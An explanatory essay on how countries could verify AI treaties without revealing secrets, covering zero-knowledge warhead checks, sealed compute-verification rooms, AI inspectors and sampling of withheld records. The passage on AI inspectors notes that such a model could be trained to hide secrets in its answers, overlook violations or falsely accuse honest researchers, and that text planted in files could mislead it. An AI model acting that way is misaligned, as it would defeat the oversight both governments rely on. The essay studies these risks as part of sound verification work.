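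Countries can reduce the risk of inspectors learning military secrets by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as do Harack and colleagues. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report, governments checking an AI agreement would want to know where the chips are, what they are doing and what the resulting models can do. Keeping the sites apart takes little effort and hides none of this. It doesn't help when a commercial data centre rents chips to the army, because the secret is then in the computing job rather than the building. A separate military data centre could also be used to train a banned model, so someone would still have to check it.

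### A measurement that reveals only a match

Nuclear scientists have worked since the 1990s on ways to check an object without revealing its design. If an inspector measures a warhead to confirm that it is real, she may learn from the measurement how to build one. An ordinary information barrier is a device that would show her only a pass or a fail. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the host, who usually keeps it between visits, has not rigged it.

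Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested a version of it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand.

Suppose a detector would count 10,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a real warhead lets 3,000 through. The host preloads the detector with the missing 7,000.

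| Object | Preloaded counts | Neutrons that get through | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warhead | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Fake | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |

The two sides agree on the total of 10,000 in advance, so an inspector who sees that total learns that the object matches but learns nothing about the 3,000. Random variation in a count of 10,000 is about 100, the square root of the count, so a reading of 9,000 is far too low to be due to chance.

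A dishonest host might prepare a preload to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host has to offer several preloaded sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the object under test and which on a reference warhead, such as one from a missile she picked herself. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a cover. Their seven detectors contained droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. They tested one pattern that matched the reference and four that did not, ten times each. They could confirm the matching pattern without learning its shape or material, and could tell significantly different objects apart. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy,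 so it shows that the principle works but did not test a finished inspection device.

The information stays secret only if the host is honest and careful. From a reading of 9,000, the inspector can tell that the object let through 1,000 fewer neutrons than a true warhead would. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent to cheating, since a host that presents a fake may also reveal something about it. But a host that prepares the wrong preload by mistake could also give away information.

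The method can only show whether two objects are alike. But a compute site runs thousands of different jobs, and an AI agreement would have to specify which are allowed.

### A closed room for computing records

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, applies similar ideas to data centres. It assumes that neither country will trust the other's chips. The check has four steps:

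1. Simple devices on the network cables take cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic in and out of the AI servers. Only the fingerprints go to the inspecting country. The owner keeps the data and calculates the same fingerprints, to make sure that nothing else got out.
2. The inspecting country later picks some of the fingerprints at random. The owner must bring the matching records into a closed room inside the data centre. If a record is missing or has changed, the owner fails the check.
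3. At least three sets of computers in the room each re-run the recorded work and check it against the rules. The owner trusts one set, the inspecting country another, and a third party the last.
4. If the computers agree, an answer in a form settled beforehand leaves the room, and both countries see it.

The answer might contain only the fingerprints of the records that passed. Glass splitters on the optical cables give each side an identical copy of every message. They contain no electronics, so both sides can examine them under a microscope.

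With this system, the inspector at the imagined site could find out whether the 3,000 chips had taken part in a large training run without learning what the government used them for. The government might still object, since a computer that the inspecting country trusts would read classified data inside the room. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits could matter there. He thinks the room could be as small as three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre. The host could also check everything that left the room, which Iran could not do with inspectors' notes.

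The closed room could also enforce a purpose limitation. Cankaya suggests that simple, secure hardware could check that both countries have signed a program before any computer runs it. The inspecting country then couldn't search the records for fraud or price-fixing unless the host agreed. Under European competition law, by contrast, a company has to discover that officials have misused its documents and then convince a court of it.

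That protection lasts only as long as both governments want it. Cankaya's design lets them check stored records again later with better software, which would help them catch violations they had missed. They could also agree to use the records for a new purpose. The records may include what ordinary customers asked an AI model, and those customers would have no say in that decision.

A check could fail because of a hardware fault, a software error or a badly designed test, not only because someone cheated. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on unclear technical evidence. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, until they know the cause. The host would therefore have the least secrecy when suspicion was highest, and would need to know before signing how much those steps could reveal.

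A later version might not need the room, because the owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a computation ran as claimed, without letting another country's computer read it. Cankaya reports that one A100, an older data-centre chip, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving every job at a large site would take far too long at that speed, but proving a small random sample might be practical.

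### An AI system as the inspector

Re-running a job can show which model did the work, but someone still has to judge whether the output helps a person build a weapon, or whether an experiment counts as banned research. A human judge would remember the training method, and a rival could later hire that judge. An AI system could read the same files, report only violations and then have its memory of everything else erased. Unlike a promise of confidentiality, this would largely solve the copy problem that Trask and colleagues describe.

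Cankaya describes two early attempts at AI inspection. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. It read measurements of a machine's power, memory and temperature, judged whether the machine was training or running a model, and listed its reasons. In *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits, but a thousand answers could reveal two thousand. A treaty should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

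Both countries would have to trust the AI reader. The host would have to believe that nobody has trained it to hide secrets in its answers or to accuse honest researchers. The inspecting country would have to believe that nobody has trained it to overlook violations, and that text in the host's files can't mislead it. Engineers can take apart a neutron detector to check it, but they can't yet confirm how a large model will behave by reading its parameters. The United States and China would each suspect a model made in the other country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a mutually trusted AI system could check complicated rules without revealing sensitive information, but says this depends on favourable developments in the technology.

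Alternatively, each country could bring its own reader. Suppose each reader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest records, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for opening an inquiry | Violations caught | False alarms per 1,000 honest records |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers must flag the record | 81% | 0.1 |
| Either reader may flag it | 99% | About 20 |

In Cankaya's draft, if the computers disagree, no answer leaves the room and an investigation starts. This is closer to the second rule, which catches more violations, but people will have to look into many more honest records, and that reveals some of what the system was meant to keep secret. Two models trained on similar data might also make the same mistakes, in which case the second model adds less than these figures suggest.

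An AI reader that reports only violations would not report other dangers. If the treaty covered only large training runs and the reader found staff discussing a released model that was attacking a hospital, it would not report the attack. The two countries could let it report a few named emergencies, but they would have to agree on the list in advance.

### The price of withheld records

Human inspectors, AI readers and closed rooms all have the same difficulty if the host may hold some records back, as managed access allows. Suppose a site has 2,000 logs, of which 40 show a violation. If a share p of the logs show a violation and an inspector reads n of them at random, her chance of finding at least one is about

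1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is 2%, so a sample of 60 logs gives her about a 70% chance. Now suppose the host may withhold 200 logs.

| Logs withheld | Violating logs among them | Chance that a sample of 60 finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% |
| 200 picked at random | About 4 | 70% |
| 200 picked by the host | 20 | 49% |
| 200 picked by the host | 40 | 0% |

Losing a tenth of the logs does no harm in itself, as the second row shows, but letting the host choose which tenth does. If 20 violating logs remain among the 1,800, the inspector could restore her 70% chance by reading about 109 logs instead of 60. If the host has withheld all 40 violating logs, she would find nothing even if she read every remaining log.

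Sealed checks are most useful for those 200 logs. If computers in a closed room can sample them along with the rest, the chance of finding a violation goes back to 70% and no foreign inspector reads a classified file. The sample can be small. Cankaya calculates that 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 1% of the records, however many records there are.

Until such a room exists, a treaty could limit withheld records by the amount of computing they represent, not by their number. At the rate assumed for the imagined site, each chip performs about 6.2 × 10^21 operations in 180 days, so roughly 1,600 chips would reach the cap of 10^25 in that time. If the allowance covered all of the host's sites together, the host could therefore keep the work of 1,000 chips secret without leaving enough unexplained computing for a banned run, but not the work of 3,000.

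### What could start now

| | Whole-lab inspection | MIRI's draft treaty | Sealed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the records | Foreign inspectors, with help from AI | Inspectors, plus automated checks at sensitive sites | Computers in a closed room |
| What leaves the site | Whatever inspectors remember or report | From challenge inspections, what is "pertinent" | An agreed answer |
| Readiness | Could start once governments agree | People could start, but some of the automated checks need development | Needs more research and testing |
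| New questions | Inspectors can ask at once | Inspectors can ask if the treaty covers them | Both countries must first accept a new program |

Open access can be set up sooner than sealed checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

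Harack and colleagues think countries could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes needs special hardware at each site and a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya wants a system that countries could install in weeks or months, for less than a tenth of what the monitored hardware costs. But in his draft he still asks readers how to install the closed room's equipment and supply it with power securely, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

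The field is also small. About 40 people attended what Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. In November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They describe checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The American and Chinese governments have not adopted any of these methods.

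Sealed checks can test only for what both countries have agreed to look for, a weakness that better engineering won't remove. An inspector talking to engineers might learn that a lab had falsified its safety tests, even if nobody had thought to check for that. The countries could use the closed room to look for falsified tests later, but only if someone first suspected them, both countries accepted the new program and the owner still had the records.

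Starting with open access also has a lasting drawback, because inspectors can't unlearn what they have learned, and a closed room built three years later would protect only newer secrets. But waiting for the room would leave a slowdown without reliable checks for those three years. The two countries could begin with human inspectors at commercial labs, where the argument that rivals can steal the secrets anyway is most plausible. They could build the first closed rooms for classified workloads, which neither government is likely to open to the other's inspectors. Until those rooms worked, a country would have to keep its classified AI computing below an agreed amount or switch the extra chips off.
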